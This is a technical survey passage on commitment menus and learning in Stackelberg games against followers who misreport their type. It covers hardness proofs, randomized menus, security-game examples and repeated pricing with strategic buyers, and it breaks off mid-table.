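In many design problems, a planner loses nothing by considering only incentive-compatible rules. If some type would lie, she can openly give him what he would have obtained by lying. That doesn't always work here, because the lie may commit the follower to an action he would never choose under his true payoffs.

For example, in the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, an honest follower always defects, so no incentive-compatible menu can give the leader more than −2 from him. Suppose her list also contains an unlikely type who values mutual cooperation at 1 instead of −1. This type is willing to cooperate if she cooperates with probability $p$ of at least 1/2, so the menu can offer him that outcome. An ordinary follower who imitates him gets $2p-3$, and the leader gets $-p$. For any $p$ above 1/2, both do better than the −2 they would get from honest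 play.

The leader does best with $p$ just above 1/2, which gives her almost −1/2. But if the follower still defects, she gets about −2.5, less than if she had offered him no deal.

### Why the best menu is hard to find

If followers are honest, the leader can find her best commitment to each type separately with a few linear programs. If they can lie, the entries of her menu affect each other. The commitment she offers one type may tempt several others to claim to be that type, and changing their entries to keep them honest may tempt still more types to lie.

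Gan and colleagues proved that this makes the problem hard by showing that menus can encode the maximum independent set problem. That problem is to find the largest set of points in a network such that no two are joined by a line. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false, no fast method can find a set reasonably close in size to the largest one in every network.

For incentive-compatible menus, the encoding uses one follower type for each point, all equally likely. The leader has two rows, $a_v$ and $b_v$, for each point $v$. The follower has three actions, and the leader gets 1 if he plays action 1 and 0 otherwise. The payoffs of type $v$ are:

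| Leader's row | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a_v$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $b_v$ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $a_w$, where $w$ is joined to $v$ | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| any other row | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Type $v$ is willing to play action 1 only if the leader commits entirely to $a_v$, and type $v$ then gets 0. If points $v$ and $w$ are joined, the leader can't get both types to play action 1, because each could raise his payoff from 0 to 1/2 by imitating the other. The types who play action 1 therefore form an independent set.

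Conversely, any independent set gives a working menu. For each type in the set, the leader commits to $a_v$ and the follower plays action 1. For every other type, she commits to $b_v$, and he plays action 2 and gets 1. No type gains by imitating another. For example, if the graph is three points in a row, the two end points form the largest independent set, and she averages 2/3. If she could always find the best menu quickly, she could find the largest independent set quickly.

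When the leader may offer a menu that leads followers to lie, the proof uses a different game. This game has an added type who has probability zero and always plays action 1, while every real type would choose another action if honest. The leader gets 1 from each follower who imitates the added type and nothing from the rest, so an incentive-compatible menu would give her nothing. As before, the types she can persuade to lie form an independent set.

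Both proofs also show that approximation is hard when the leader's payoffs are scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Unless P = NP, for any constant $\varepsilon>0$, no polynomial-time method can guarantee her more than a fraction $1/N^{1-\varepsilon}$ of the best average payoff from an incentive-compatible menu, where $N$ is the number of types. The limit for other menus is the same with $N-1$ in place of $N$. Both limits hold even if the follower has only three actions.

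A simple method guarantees at least $1/N$ of the best menu's average payoff, which is almost as good as these limits allow. The leader picks one type and finds the menu that gives her the most from him alone. To do this, she solves a linear program for each type she might want him to imitate and each pair of actions for their two entries. She fills every other entry with the same commitment as the chosen type's own entry, so that he has no reason to imitate those types. She repeats this for every type, multiplies each result by the type's probability, and keeps the menu with the highest product. The best menu's average payoff is a sum of $N$ parts, one for each type, and the menu she keeps is worth at least as much as the largest part.

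This guarantee is weak when there are many types, but with few types the leader can find the best menu exactly. She lists every way of assigning actions to the types and, if lies are allowed, every way the types might imitate each other. She then solves a linear program for each combination. With 5 types and 10 follower actions, there are 100,000 combinations for an incentive-compatible menu and over 300 million if lies are allowed. For larger problems, Gan and colleagues wrote a program that represents the same choices with yes-or-no variables, which standard software can search more efficiently.

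Conitzer and Sandholm had already shown in 2006 that finding the leader's best single strategy, without a menu, is also NP-hard.

### Randomizing over outcomes

The leader can do better if she randomizes over outcomes, and the menu is sometimes easier to compute. In a randomized menu, each type's entry is a probability distribution over several outcomes. The follower chooses which type to imitate before he knows which outcome the leader will draw.

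Gan and colleagues show the benefit with another defender and poacher. The defender gets 1 if she patrols the area he attacks and −1 if she doesn't. He has three equally likely types:

| Patrol, attack | Type Z | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area 1, area 1 | −1 | 0 | −2 |
| Area 1, area 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Area 2, area 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Area 2, area 2 | −1 | −2 | 0 |

Type Z is fully opposed to the defender, so he attacks whichever area she patrols less. Suppose that his entry in an ordinary menu has him attack area 1. She then patrols that area at most half the time. Type A can get at least 1/2 by imitating type Z, so he must end up with at least that much. He can do so only by attacking area 1 while she patrols it at most half the time, which gives her nothing. If type Z attacks area 2 instead, the same argument applies to type B. She gets nothing from type Z either, so she can gain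 from only one of the three types, and her average payoff is at most 1/3.

With a randomized menu, she still splits her patrols almost evenly for type Z, but tosses a coin to choose which area to patrol very slightly less, and he attacks that area. Anyone imitating type Z has to attack the area the coin picks. Type A would get 1/2 when the coin picks area 1 and −1 when it picks area 2, an average of −1/4. Type B's average is the same.

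Under the menu's entry for type A, the defender always patrols area 1 and the poacher attacks there, which gives him 0 and her 1. Type B's entry does the same with area 2. Both types prefer this to a payoff of −1/4, so they tell the truth, and the defender averages 2/3, as much as she would get from honest poachers.

A mixed strategy already randomizes over patrols, but it can't replace this coin. The commitment is practically the same whichever way the coin lands, and only the follower's action changes. The coin deters an imitator because he can't be sure which action he will end up taking.

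Randomizing also helps a little in the first poaching example. If the defender lets an apparent type B attack area 1 in a quarter of cases, type A would average exactly 0 from imitating him and still have no reason to lie. Her loss on type B falls by a quarter, and her average rises from 0.2475 to about 0.2481.

The leader never needs more than one commitment per follower action in a distribution, although a distribution could include infinitely many. If two outcomes in an entry have the same action, she can replace them with one that averages their commitments. Expected payoffs don't change, because they are linear in her strategy, and the action is still a best response, because best-response regions are convex.

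The best randomized incentive-compatible menu is therefore the solution of one linear program. Let $z^\theta_{ij}$ be the probability that the leader plays row $i$ and the follower plays action $j$ when he appears to be type $\theta$. She solves

$$\max_z\;\sum_\theta\pi_\theta\sum_{i,j}z^\theta_{ij}\,u^L(i,j)$$

subject to

$$\sum_i z^\theta_{ij}\,u^F_\theta(i,j)\;\ge\;\sum_i z^\theta_{ij}\,u^F_\theta(i,k)\quad\text{for all }\theta,j,k,$$

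$$\sum_{i,j}z^\theta_{ij}\,u^F_\theta(i,j)\;\ge\;\sum_{i,j}z^\beta_{ij}\,u^F_\theta(i,j)\quad\text{for all }\theta,\beta,$$

where the numbers $z^\theta_{ij}$ for each type are non-negative and add up to 1. The first condition makes each action a best response for the type in question, and the second makes the menu incentive compatible. To recover the menu, she adds up the numbers for action $j$, which gives the probability of that outcome, and divides them by this total to get the commitment that goes with it.

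In an ordinary menu, the leader has to choose exactly one action for each type, and these yes-or-no choices make the best menu hard to find. Randomizing replaces them with probabilities. The incentive condition is just as important, because it determines in advance which types imitate which. Gan and colleagues proved that without this condition, the best randomized menu is as hard to approximate as the best ordinary one.

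### If the follower drops the act

All these menus depend on the follower continuing to act like the type he pretends to be, even after the leader has committed. In the first poaching example, type A is honest only because imitating type B would require him to attack area 2. If he could stop pretending once the patrols were fixed, he would imitate type B until then and attack area 1.

No other menu would help the defender against such a poacher, even if she randomized. At any commitment $x$, type B can get $|2x-1|$ by attacking the area she patrols less, and she loses at least that much to him. She can get at most $|2x-1|$ from type A. Type B can choose the same entry as type A, so on average he gets at least as much as she can gain from type A. The two types are equally likely, so her overall average can't exceed 0, which the even split already gives her. A similar argument limits her to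 0 in the example with three types.

Gan, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Generalized Principal-Agency*, study this freer kind of follower in a model that also covers contracts and other design problems. The follower reports a type, the leader commits, and the follower then responds however he likes. The incentive condition is stricter because honesty must now be at least as good for him as lying and then playing his true best response. The leader can still compute the best randomized menu in polynomial time, while the best ordinary menu and the best single strategy remain hard to compute. She also loses nothing by requiring honesty, because a liar can no longer commit himself to an action he dislikes.

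A leader who suspects that the follower will stop pretending might do better to look for evidence he can't fake. Gan and colleagues consider a principal who learns about an agent's type through an interview or an internship, at some cost. In the first poaching example, rangers could check current black-market prices. Knowing the poacher's type for certain raises the defender's average payoff only from 0.2475 to 0.25 if he keeps pretending, but from 0 to 0.25 if he doesn't.

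### Tests on random games

Gan and colleagues also compared menus with simpler approaches in randomly generated games. They drew all payoffs uniformly between 0 and 1 and then mixed each follower type's payoffs with the opposite of the leader's:

$$u^F_\theta\;\leftarrow\;(1-\alpha)\,u^F_\theta-\alpha\,u^L.$$

At $\alpha=0$ the players' interests are unrelated, and at $\alpha=1$ the game is zero-sum. The type probabilities were also random. Each result is the leader's payoff as a share of what she would get from honest followers, averaged over 50 games.

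Menus did clearly better than the best single strategy. Even when the leader required incentive compatibility, they brought her close to the payoff she would get against honest followers. In almost all the experiments, they did even better without that requirement.

On average, though, a leader who trusted deceitful followers often lost little, and sometimes she did better than against honest ones. A follower who lies for his own benefit therefore doesn't necessarily hurt the leader, although she can still lose a lot in particular games.

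The leader lost the most from trusting the follower when $\alpha$ was around 0.5. When $\alpha$ is close to 1, all types are nearly the same, so the follower has little to lie about. When it is close to 0, the players have less reason to disagree, and a lie that helps the follower is less likely to harm the leader. With $\alpha$ at 0.5 and five types, the differences between trusting and using a menu shrank quickly as both players got more actions. Gan and colleagues attribute this to the greater randomness of larger games, which has much the same effect as a lower $\alpha$.

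Adding types had the opposite effect. With up to 50 types to imitate, followers found more profitable lies, and the trusting leader's payoff fell. The leader's payoff under the best randomized incentive-compatible menu fell much more slowly. That menu was also practical to compute, while some of the others took more than an hour to find.

These games probably understate the danger in security settings. All the types in a given game share one value of $\alpha$, so they are equally opposed to the leader. The games therefore never mix a fully opposed type with friendlier ones, which is the mix that hurt the leader in the earlier tests on security games.

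The menus also rely on followers breaking ties as planned, and Bulinski and colleagues' result on mixed commitments suggests this is a real concern. In the first poaching example, type A is indifferent between the areas when the defender patrols area 1 three quarters of the time. If he attacked area 2, she would get about −0.5 instead of 0.5.

She can guard against this by moving each commitment slightly away from the tie. If she patrols area 1 with probability 0.74 for type A and 0.51 for type B, each type strictly prefers the area she chose for it, and neither wants to imitate the other. Her average falls from 0.2475 to about 0.228. Gan and colleagues report that their experiments also confirm that the menus are robust to how ties break.

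### The list of types

A menu protects the leader only against lies she has anticipated. In poaching, a few price levels might produce a short list of types, but she will rarely know every payoff a follower might have. Birmpas and colleagues note that finding the best menu looks very hard when the follower can claim any payoffs. In that case, she can no longer write out one entry per type.

The leader may also have an accurate list of the possible follower types but not know how likely each one is. The average payoff that these menus maximize is then undefined, but she can still compare menus by the worst ratio of what she gets to what she would have got from an honest follower.

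## Menus judged by their worst case, without probabilities

A defender who doesn't know how common each type of attacker is could look for the menu that does best against the worst type. In their paper on learning defenders, Gan and colleagues show that this standard doesn't distinguish good menus from useless ones, because of the fully opposed type. His own entry in any menu has him attack the target that is best for him and therefore worst for her, so she gets at most her maximin value $M$ from it. If he prefers another entry, she gets even less. Every menu's worst case is therefore at most $M$. But a defender who trusts what she learns also gets at least $M$, because no lie can push her lower, so by this standard she has no reason to do anything else.

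### Comparing with an honest attacker

The fully opposed type would hold the defender to $M$ even if he were honest, so Gan and colleagues don't count that against a menu. They compare what she gets from each type with what she would have got from him if he had been honest. Let $v_\theta$ be her payoff from her best commitment against an honest attacker of type $\theta$, and let $\hat\theta$ be the type he chooses to imitate under the menu. The menu's efficiency is the smallest ratio over all types:

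$$\min_\theta\;\frac{u^L\bigl(c^{\hat\theta},i^{\hat\theta}\bigr)}{v_\theta}.$$

This ratio makes sense only if the leader's payoffs aren't negative, so a constant is first added to all of them. Efficiency then lies between 0 and 1. It can't exceed 1 because the ratio is at most 1 for the attacker type with the highest $v_\theta$. Whichever type he imitates, the menu entry for the imitated type gives her no more than an honest attacker of that type would, and so no more than $v_\theta$. For other types the ratio can be above 1, since a lie sometimes helps her.

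A reviewer of Gan and colleagues' paper called the measure somewhat ad hoc, and the added constant is a real weakness. In the game with one guard and two targets, the defender got −1/4 from an honest attacker and −1/2 from a liar. If she adds 1 to her payoffs, the ratio is $0.5/0.75$, or about 0.67. If she adds 10, it is $9.5/9.75$, or about 0.97, although nothing about the game has changed. With a constant $K$, the ratio for a type who gives her $u$ instead of $v$ is

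$$\frac{u+K}{v+K}=1-\frac{v-u}{v+K}.$$

When $K$ is large, the denominator is nearly the same for every type, so the measure ranks menus by their largest absolute loss. A small $K$ gives more weight to losses on types from whom the leader could have gained little anyway.

### A small change in coverage

For the rest of this section, we add 1 to the defender's payoffs in the guard game. She then gets 1 if the guard stops the attack and 0 otherwise, so her expected payoff is the coverage of the attacked target.

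The attacker values A at 3 and B at 1. He gets 0.75 by being honest and 1.5 by claiming to be fully opposed to the leader, because she responds to that claim by playing (0.50, 0.50). Gan and colleagues suggest that she respond with (0.50, 0.49) instead. A fully opposed attacker would then strictly prefer B, so anyone imitating him has to attack B. The lying attacker then gets 0.51, less than the 0.75 he would get by being honest.

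They also mention a general rule under which the leader always covers the second target, B, 0.01 less than she has learned to. This would remove the incentive for that particular lie, but it would hurt her against an honest attacker. She would play (0.75, 0.24) instead of (0.75, 0.25), so he would prefer B and her payoff would drop from 0.75 to 0.24. She should therefore make the change only for the fully opposed type. If these are the only two types, neither gains by lying, and the menu's efficiency is $0.49/0.50=0.98$. The efficiency approaches 1 as she makes the change smaller.

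She can't make it too small, though. At (0.50, 0.49), an attacker could pose as fully opposed to her but slightly careless. He would attack A, giving up only 0.01 of his claimed payoff, and really get 1.5. For such cases, Bulinski and colleagues point to a more cautious equilibrium, in which the leader assumes that the follower will choose the response that is worst for her among those that give him a payoff within $\delta$ of his best. With $\delta=0.05$, she would have to go slightly beyond (0.525, 0.475) to rule out an attack on A, which lowers the efficiency to about 0.95.

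Another reviewer noticed that the trick seems to depend on A being the more valuable target. Suppose some attackers value A at 1 and B at 2. An honest attacker of this type gets 2/3. If he claims to be fully opposed, he faces (0.50, 0.49), attacks B and gets 1.02, so the change that deters liars who prefer A gives him a reason to lie.

### Building the menu one type at a time

With a finite list of types, Gan and colleagues find the most efficient menu in polynomial time. The three types in the guard game show how:

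| Type | Value of A | Value of B | Coverage of A and B if he is honest | He attacks | Her payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 3/4, 1/4 | A | 3/4 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1/3, 2/3 | B | 2/3 |
| Z (fully opposed) | 1 | 1 | 1/2, 1/2 | A or B | 1/2 |

The algorithm tests whether some menu reaches a given efficiency $\xi$. It first sorts the types by her payoff from honest attackers, highest first, and then writes their entries in that order. For type $\ell$, it calculates the lowest acceptable coverage of each target $i$:

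$$h_i=\max\left\{0,\;\frac{\xi v_\ell-p^L_i}{r^L_i-p^L_i},\;\max_{k<\ell}\frac{r^k_i-U_k}{r^k_i-p^k_i}\right\}.$$

Here $r^k_i$ and $p^k_i$ are type $k$'s reward and penalty at target $i$, and $U_k$ is his payoff from his own entry. The second term is the coverage at which an attack on $i$ gives the defender a fraction $\xi$ of $v_\ell$. The third is the coverage at which no earlier type would rather attack $i$ than keep his own entry.

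The algorithm then assigns type $\ell$ the target he likes best at these coverages. His entry covers that target with probability $h_i$. It covers every other target with the lower of $h_i$ and the coverage the leader would use against him if he were honest, so she never needs more guards than she has, though she may leave one partly idle.

With $\xi=0.75$, the entries are:

| Type | Lowest acceptable coverage of A and B | He attacks | Coverage in his entry | His payoff |
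|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5625, 0.5625 | A | 0.5625, 0.25 | 1.3125 |
| 2 | 0.5625, 0.5 | B | 1/3, 0.5 | 1 |
| Z | 0.5625, 0.5 | B | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 |

No type gains by imitating another, and the defender gets at least three quarters of the honest payoff from each.

With $\xi=0.9$ the construction fails. Type 1 would keep his own entry only if any entry that sends him to A covers A with probability at least 0.675, and type 2 would keep his only if any entry that sends him to B covers B with probability at least 0.6. Type Z attacks whichever target has less coverage, so the leader would have to cover both with probability at least 0.6. She has only one guard, so the two probabilities can't add up to more than 1. The largest ratio that works is 0.75, which she finds by binary search, halving the range of possible ratios at each step. A reviewer asked whether a tiny optimal ratio could make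 this search very long. Twenty halvings are enough to find the ratio to within one millionth, but if it is close to zero, finding it to within a small percentage of its value could take many more.

The method works because the types are ordered from highest honest value to lowest. If a later type imitates an earlier one, the defender gets at least $\xi$ times the earlier type's honest value, and therefore at least $\xi$ times the later type's. She only has to prevent earlier types from imitating later ones, which the third term in the formula does.

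The later types are also honest, because each gets his favorite among all the outcomes acceptable at his turn. These include the earlier entries, so he has no reason to choose one of them over his own. The menu is therefore incentive compatible, even though the algorithm searches only for a high ratio.

To prove that the algorithm finds a menu reaching $\xi$ whenever one exists, Gan and colleagues start from any such menu and replace its entries with the algorithm's, one by one. Each replacement keeps the ratio at $\xi$ or above and makes one more type report honestly, so the algorithm's full menu also reaches $\xi$. The defender therefore loses nothing by insisting on honesty here, whereas in general games with known probabilities she could sometimes gain from a type's lie.

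In the paper's tests, the calculation took 3.5 seconds for 1,000 types and 100 targets and about eight minutes for 5,000 types and 500 targets, excluding the time to find the honest commitments. The time grew roughly with the square of the number of types, as expected when each entry must be checked against all the earlier ones.

The measure depends only on the worst ratio, so the algorithm gives away payoff that the defender could keep. In the example, type 1 would still be honest if his entry covered A with probability 0.75 instead of 0.5625, and the defender would then get the full honest payoff from him. The menu's efficiency would stay at 0.75 because type 2 sets that limit. A defender who uses this method should therefore check the finished menu and raise the coverage wherever doing so would not make any type start lying.

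She can also raise the limit itself by randomizing over outcomes, as in the previous section. Suppose type Z's entry splits the guard evenly but sends him to A with probability 0.44 and to B otherwise. Imitating him is now less attractive to type 2 and only somewhat more attractive to type 1. With suitable entries for those two types, the efficiency rises from 0.75 to about 0.915. She can find such a menu by changing the earlier linear program for randomized menus to maximize $\xi$ instead of an average, with the added condition that she gets at least $\xi v_\theta$ from each type.

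### Why general games are harder

In a security game, more coverage at a target is better for the defender and worse for every type of attacker, so one number per target is enough to describe which outcomes the defender can safely offer. In a general Stackelberg game, two follower types can rank the leader's strategies in opposite ways, so no such number exists.

Gan and colleagues proved that finding the most efficient ordinary menu is then NP-hard. Their proof uses the vertex cover problem, which asks whether some $k$ points in a network touch all of its lines. The leader has one row for each point and one special row. She gets 1 if the follower plays action 1, 1/2 if he plays action 2 and nothing if he plays action 3. The list contains three kinds of follower:

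- For each line there is one type. If honest, he plays action 1 only when she commits entirely to the special row.
- One awkward type never gives her more than 1/2. To get even that, she needs an entry that avoids the special row and has the follower play action 2.
- $k$ easygoing types play action 1 whatever she does.

Suppose the leader wants an efficiency of 1. The entry she needs for the awkward type is worth 0.9 to every line type, which is more than he gets by being honest. If he chose it, she would get only 1/2 from him. She therefore has to offer each line type something better, which means committing to the endpoints of his line while he plays action 1. Only the easygoing types' entries can contain such an offer, because no other type would really play action 1 there. This leaves her $k$ entries to satisfy all the line types, which is possible exactly when some set of $k$ points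 touches every line.

This result is about menus with a single outcome per type, as are the results about average payoffs. The linear program for randomized menus also works in general games, as long as the leader requires incentive compatibility.

### When the list of types is infinite or unknown

The ordering algorithm needs to go through the types one at a time, so it can't handle an attacker who might have any payoffs. For this case, Gan and colleagues propose a rule that the defender can apply to whatever type she learns, without considering the others. She plays her usual best commitment $c$ against that type, but she no longer always steers him to the tied target that is best for her. She picks among all his best responses at random, choosing target $i$ with probability

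$$\frac{e^{\varphi\,u^L(c,i)}}{\sum_{j\in BR(c)}e^{\varphi\,u^L(c,j)}}.$$

This is a softmax, as in the quantal response model, but here the defender deliberately acts as if she were not fully rational. Her choice of target doesn't matter to an honest attacker, for whom the targets are all equally good, but it does matter to a liar, because the targets tie only under his fake payoffs. The parameter $\varphi$ sets how strongly she favors her own best target. At 0 she picks each target with equal probability, and when $\varphi$ is very large she trusts what she learns, as before.

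The table shows what this does in the guard game against the attacker who values A at 3, if he can lie only about the value of A:

| $\varphi$ | Her payoff if he is honest | His best claim for A | His true payoff | Her payoff after the lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| very large (trusting) | 0.75 | just above 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.747 | about 1.33 | 1.15 | 0.54 |
| 1 | 0.56 | about 0.6 | 1.03 | 0.52 |

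With $\varphi=10$, the leader loses almost nothing by using the rule if the attacker is honest, and the rule removes nearly half of what he gains by lying. But he still lies, and she recovers only 0.04 of the 0.25 she had lost. With $\varphi=1$, she loses much more against honest attackers and does slightly worse against this liar. The rule guarantees neither honesty nor any particular efficiency.

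In this example, the attacker's best lie against this rule is no longer that the game is zero-sum. With $\varphi=10$, he does better by claiming that A is worth somewhat more than B, which makes her more likely to send him to A, though she also covers A a little more. With $\varphi=1$, her choice of target depends less on his claim, so he does better by claiming that A is worth less than B, which lowers the coverage of A. Gan and colleagues say they don't know how to compute his best lie when he can choose from infinitely many types.

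In this game, no ordinary menu gives the defender a higher efficiency than trusting what she learns. Suppose attackers may value either target at any amount. The entry for the fully opposed type must have him attack one of the targets, say A, with coverage of at most 1/2. An attacker who values A at 100 and B at 1 can therefore get at least 50 by claiming to be that type. He can get that much only if he attacks A and the defender covers it at most half the time, so she gets at most 0.5 from him, against 0.99 if he were honest. As his value for A rises further, the ratio of these two payoffs approaches 1/2. A defender who trusts what she learns is already guaranteed that ratio.

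### What the experiments found

Gan and colleagues also compared the menus in the earlier tests on security games, which had 100 types, 10 guards and 50 targets. As in the previous section, they mixed random payoffs with those of a fully opposed type. In a second set of tests, they weighted the two equally and varied the number of targets, with one guard for every five targets. Each result is an average of at least 50 runs.

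When the lists held only randomly generated types, the most efficient menu was better than trusting by a noticeable but very small margin. Most versions of the softmax rule also performed similarly to the others, except the one with $\varphi=10$. An attacker who has to choose from 100 random types will rarely find one that makes the defender leave his favorite target poorly protected.

With the fully opposed type on every list, the best menu did far better than trusting. Its efficiency stayed very high, sometimes close to 1. The softmax rule usually performed between the two, but it can occasionally beat the best ordinary menu because it randomizes and the menu doesn't. A reviewer of the submitted version found one small region of the results where this happened.

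All these tests used finite lists, even the tests of the softmax rule, so they don't show how that rule would do against an attacker who can claim anything.

### Later work and what remains open

A reviewer called it very restrictive to assume that both sides know the list of possible types. The reviewer suggested that the defender instead learn the attacker's type, allow a margin of error, and prepare for the worst type within that margin. This would deal with noisy data but not with a deliberate lie. The attacker who values A at 3 can make the defender learn a value of 1, and no reasonable margin for noise would reach from 1 to 3. The intervals of Butler and colleagues avoid this problem only because their defender works out how the deceiver would distort the data, and because the deceiver controls only part of it.

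Menus over a continuous range of claims have proved manageable when the range has one dimension. Nguyen and Yadav (2022) return to the rational attacker who imitates a less rational one, whose behavior the defender summarizes in the number $\lambda$. In their model, she may learn a value somewhat above or below the one he imitates, and he can't predict the error. They proved that her best menu needs only two coverages. She first picks the value of $\lambda$ she wants him to imitate. If she learns that value or a lower one, allowing for the error, she plays one coverage. If she learns a higher value, she plays another coverage, chosen to hurt him. Knowing more about how the errors arise wouldn't help her, because he chooses a value at which they make no difference.

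In the experiments, lying raised the attacker's payoff by 61 percent against a naive defender, and his uncertainty about what she would learn reduced it by only about 4 percent. The menu greatly reduced the effect of his deception, and computing it took 13 seconds for 100 targets, compared with about 25 minutes for the earlier method of Nguyen and colleagues. But the defender in this model knows the attacker's payoffs and that he is actually rational. He can make infinitely many possible claims but has only one true type, so she doesn't have to balance the interests of different attackers.

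*Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design* also uses no probabilities over the follower's private number. Its measure of the leader's performance is her worst-case regret, and the follower has a limited budget for distorting what she observes. In the paper's class of quadratic games, a simple learning rule has regret of the same order as the proven lower bound if the follower is approximately rational. The paper leaves more general games to future work.

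No one has yet shown how to compute the best menu when the attacker's full payoffs can vary continuously. A defender can approximate the range with a long list of types, and the ordering algorithm is fast enough to handle thousands of them, but its guarantee covers only the types on the list. With many targets, even thousands of types would be spread thinly over the attacker's possible payoffs.

A leader who does have probabilities can aim for a good average outcome instead. *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?* (Albert and Dawkins, 2025) shows that such a leader can gain from learning over repeated play even if the follower is free to choose every response strategically, rather than having to fake the same payoffs throughout.

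## Repeated play against a follower who looks ahead

The models of imitative deception above leave out the players' payoffs while the leader is learning. In repeated play these payoffs count, so whether a lie benefits the follower overall depends on how much the follower cares about later rounds and how soon the leader reacts.

Economists measure patience with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, where a payoff $t$ rounds from now counts $\gamma^t$ times as much as the same payoff today. One can also read $\gamma$ as the probability that the follower will still be playing in the next round. A payoff of 1 in every round is worth $T_\gamma=1/(1-\gamma)$ in total, which is the follower's effective horizon. It is ten rounds if $\gamma=0.9$ and a hundred if $\gamma=0.99$.

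In the game with the unknown number $a$, lying lost the follower 0.37 over the six rounds of the search and then gained him 0.79 in every later round. Most of the loss, 0.3, came in the first round. If $\gamma$ is below about 0.71, lying isn't worthwhile, because the gains start only after six rounds. If the leader waited longer before acting on his answers, even a much more patient follower would lose by lying.

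### Buyers who reject prices they would gladly pay

This idea first appeared in research on pricing. *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed, 2013) studies a seller of advertising space who offers the same buyer a price in each of $T$ rounds, which the buyer accepts or rejects. The seller is the leader and the buyer is the follower.

Standard learning algorithms guarantee the seller nearly as much as the best fixed price would have earned, given the buyer's responses. This guarantee is of little use here because a buyer who values each ad at 0.8 can reject every price above 0.05, and the seller will learn to charge 0.05, which is the best price against those responses. Amin and colleagues therefore measured the seller's regret against what a truthful buyer would have paid. They also cite evidence that advertisers in search-ad auctions behave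 strategically and that this lowers the seller's revenue.

Their simplest algorithm starts at a price of 1 and multiplies it by a number $\beta$ slightly below 1 after each rejection. For $T=10{,}000$ they set $\beta=100/101$, so each rejection lowers the price by about 1 percent. A buyer with value $v$ does best to keep rejecting until the price is low enough and then to accept every time. He stops when accepting the price $p$ now is worth as much as waiting one round for $\beta p$, which happens at

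$$p=v\,\frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma\beta}.$$

With $\gamma=0.9$ he ends up paying about 92 percent of his value. With $\gamma=0.99$ he pays about half, and with $\gamma=0.999$ only 9 percent.

The seller's regret under this algorithm is at most of order $T_\gamma\sqrt T$. *Revenue Optimization in Posted-Price Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (2014) shows that no algorithm in a broad family of such algorithms can have regret below order $\sqrt T$. It also gives a different algorithm, designed to deter the buyer from rejecting prices below his value. The regret of this second algorithm is within a factor of about $\log T$ of the best possible.

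No algorithm protects the seller from a buyer who is as patient as she is. Amin and colleagues proved that, whatever algorithm she uses, some buyer causes her a regret of at least $T_\gamma/12$. If the buyer doesn't discount future rounds, $T_\gamma$ equals the number of rounds $T$, so her regret averages at least $1/12$ per round.

The proof reduces the whole repeated game to a single sale. A buyer with value $v$ can always behave as a buyer with value $b$ would, so the seller's algorithm works like a menu from which the buyer picks a value to imitate. No menu can charge every buyer close to his true value, because a buyer with value 1 would then imitate one with value 0.5. The seller can avoid this only if the buyer is too impatient to keep up the imitation.

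### Reacting slowly

Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022), in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, turned this into a general defense. The leader announces a learning algorithm in which a response has no effect on her commitments until $D$ rounds later. The follower knows the algorithm and the leader's payoffs, and he plans his responses to maximize his total discounted payoff. All payoffs lie between 0 and 1.

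Suppose he plans a response that pays him less than his best response in that round. If he gave the best response instead, her commitments over the next $D-1$ rounds would stay the same. After that, the change could cost him at most 1 per round, which is worth $\gamma^D/(1-\gamma)$ to him when he makes the choice. He therefore never gives up more than this amount in any round. To hold it below a chosen $\varepsilon$, the leader can set

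$$D=\bigl\lceil T_\gamma\log(T_\gamma/\varepsilon)\bigr\rceil.$$

The shortest delays that hold it to $\varepsilon=0.01$ are slightly below this formula:

| Discount factor | Effective horizon | Delay needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 rounds | 8 rounds |
| 0.9 | 10 rounds | 66 rounds |
| 0.99 | 100 rounds | 917 rounds |
| 0.999 | 1,000 rounds | 11,508 rounds |

In the game with $a=0.2$, the follower's two columns differ in value by $|0.8-x|$ when the leader plays row 1 with probability $x$. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, he can lie without losing more than $\varepsilon$ only when $x$ is between 0.79 and 0.81. The earlier lie required a false answer at $x=0.5$, which lowered his payoff by 0.3. If $\gamma=0.9$, the leader can make that answer unprofitable by delaying her reaction by 34 rounds. She can then commit to slightly less than 0.79 and get nearly that much, whereas the lie held her to 0.01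 when she reacted at once. Unlike a menu, this doesn't require a list of types.

The follower now behaves almost like a myopic one, but the leader's algorithm must tolerate responses that are slightly wrong, possibly in the way that hurts the leader most. It must also work with old data.

### Learning from late and slightly wrong answers

The leader could run $D$ copies of a learning algorithm in rotation, so that each copy receives only the follower's responses to its own commitments from $D$ rounds earlier. This multiplies her regret by up to $D$. She usually does better with the method of Haghtalab and colleagues, in which she makes one trial at a time and plays the best commitment found so far while she waits.

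For example, suppose a seller faces a buyer with a fixed value of 0.8 and $\gamma=0.9$. She knows only that his value is between 0 and 1. She offers a price of 0.5 and allows a margin of error of 0.25, a quarter of the interval. Rejecting would cost him 0.3, which is more than the margin, so he buys, and she raises her lower limit to $0.5-0.25=0.25$. For the next 37 rounds she ignores his responses and charges a price he will certainly accept, which at this stage is 0.

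Her second trial is at 0.625 with a margin of 0.1875. Rejecting would cost him only 0.175, so he might lie and reject. She would then lower her upper limit to 0.8125, which is still above his true value of 0.8. Whether he lies or not, the interval shrinks by a quarter and still contains his value. The waits grow longer as the margins shrink, but the price she charges during them also gets closer to his value. Her total regret is of order $\log T+T_\gamma\log T_\gamma$.

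For security games, Haghtalab and colleagues found a new search method that also works well when the attacker's lies are small. If the defender protects no target needlessly, her best coverage also makes the attacker's best payoff as low as possible, and the method relies on this. So if he attacks a target during a trial, her final coverage must protect that target at least as well as the trial did.

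Suppose one guard protects targets A and B, which are worth 2 and 1 to the attacker, and he gets nothing if the guard stops him. The best coverage is $(2/3, 1/3)$. In each trial, the defender gives both targets the coverage she already knows they need and divides the rest evenly:

| Coverage tried | He attacks | Coverage A and B are known to need |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | A | 0.5, 0 |
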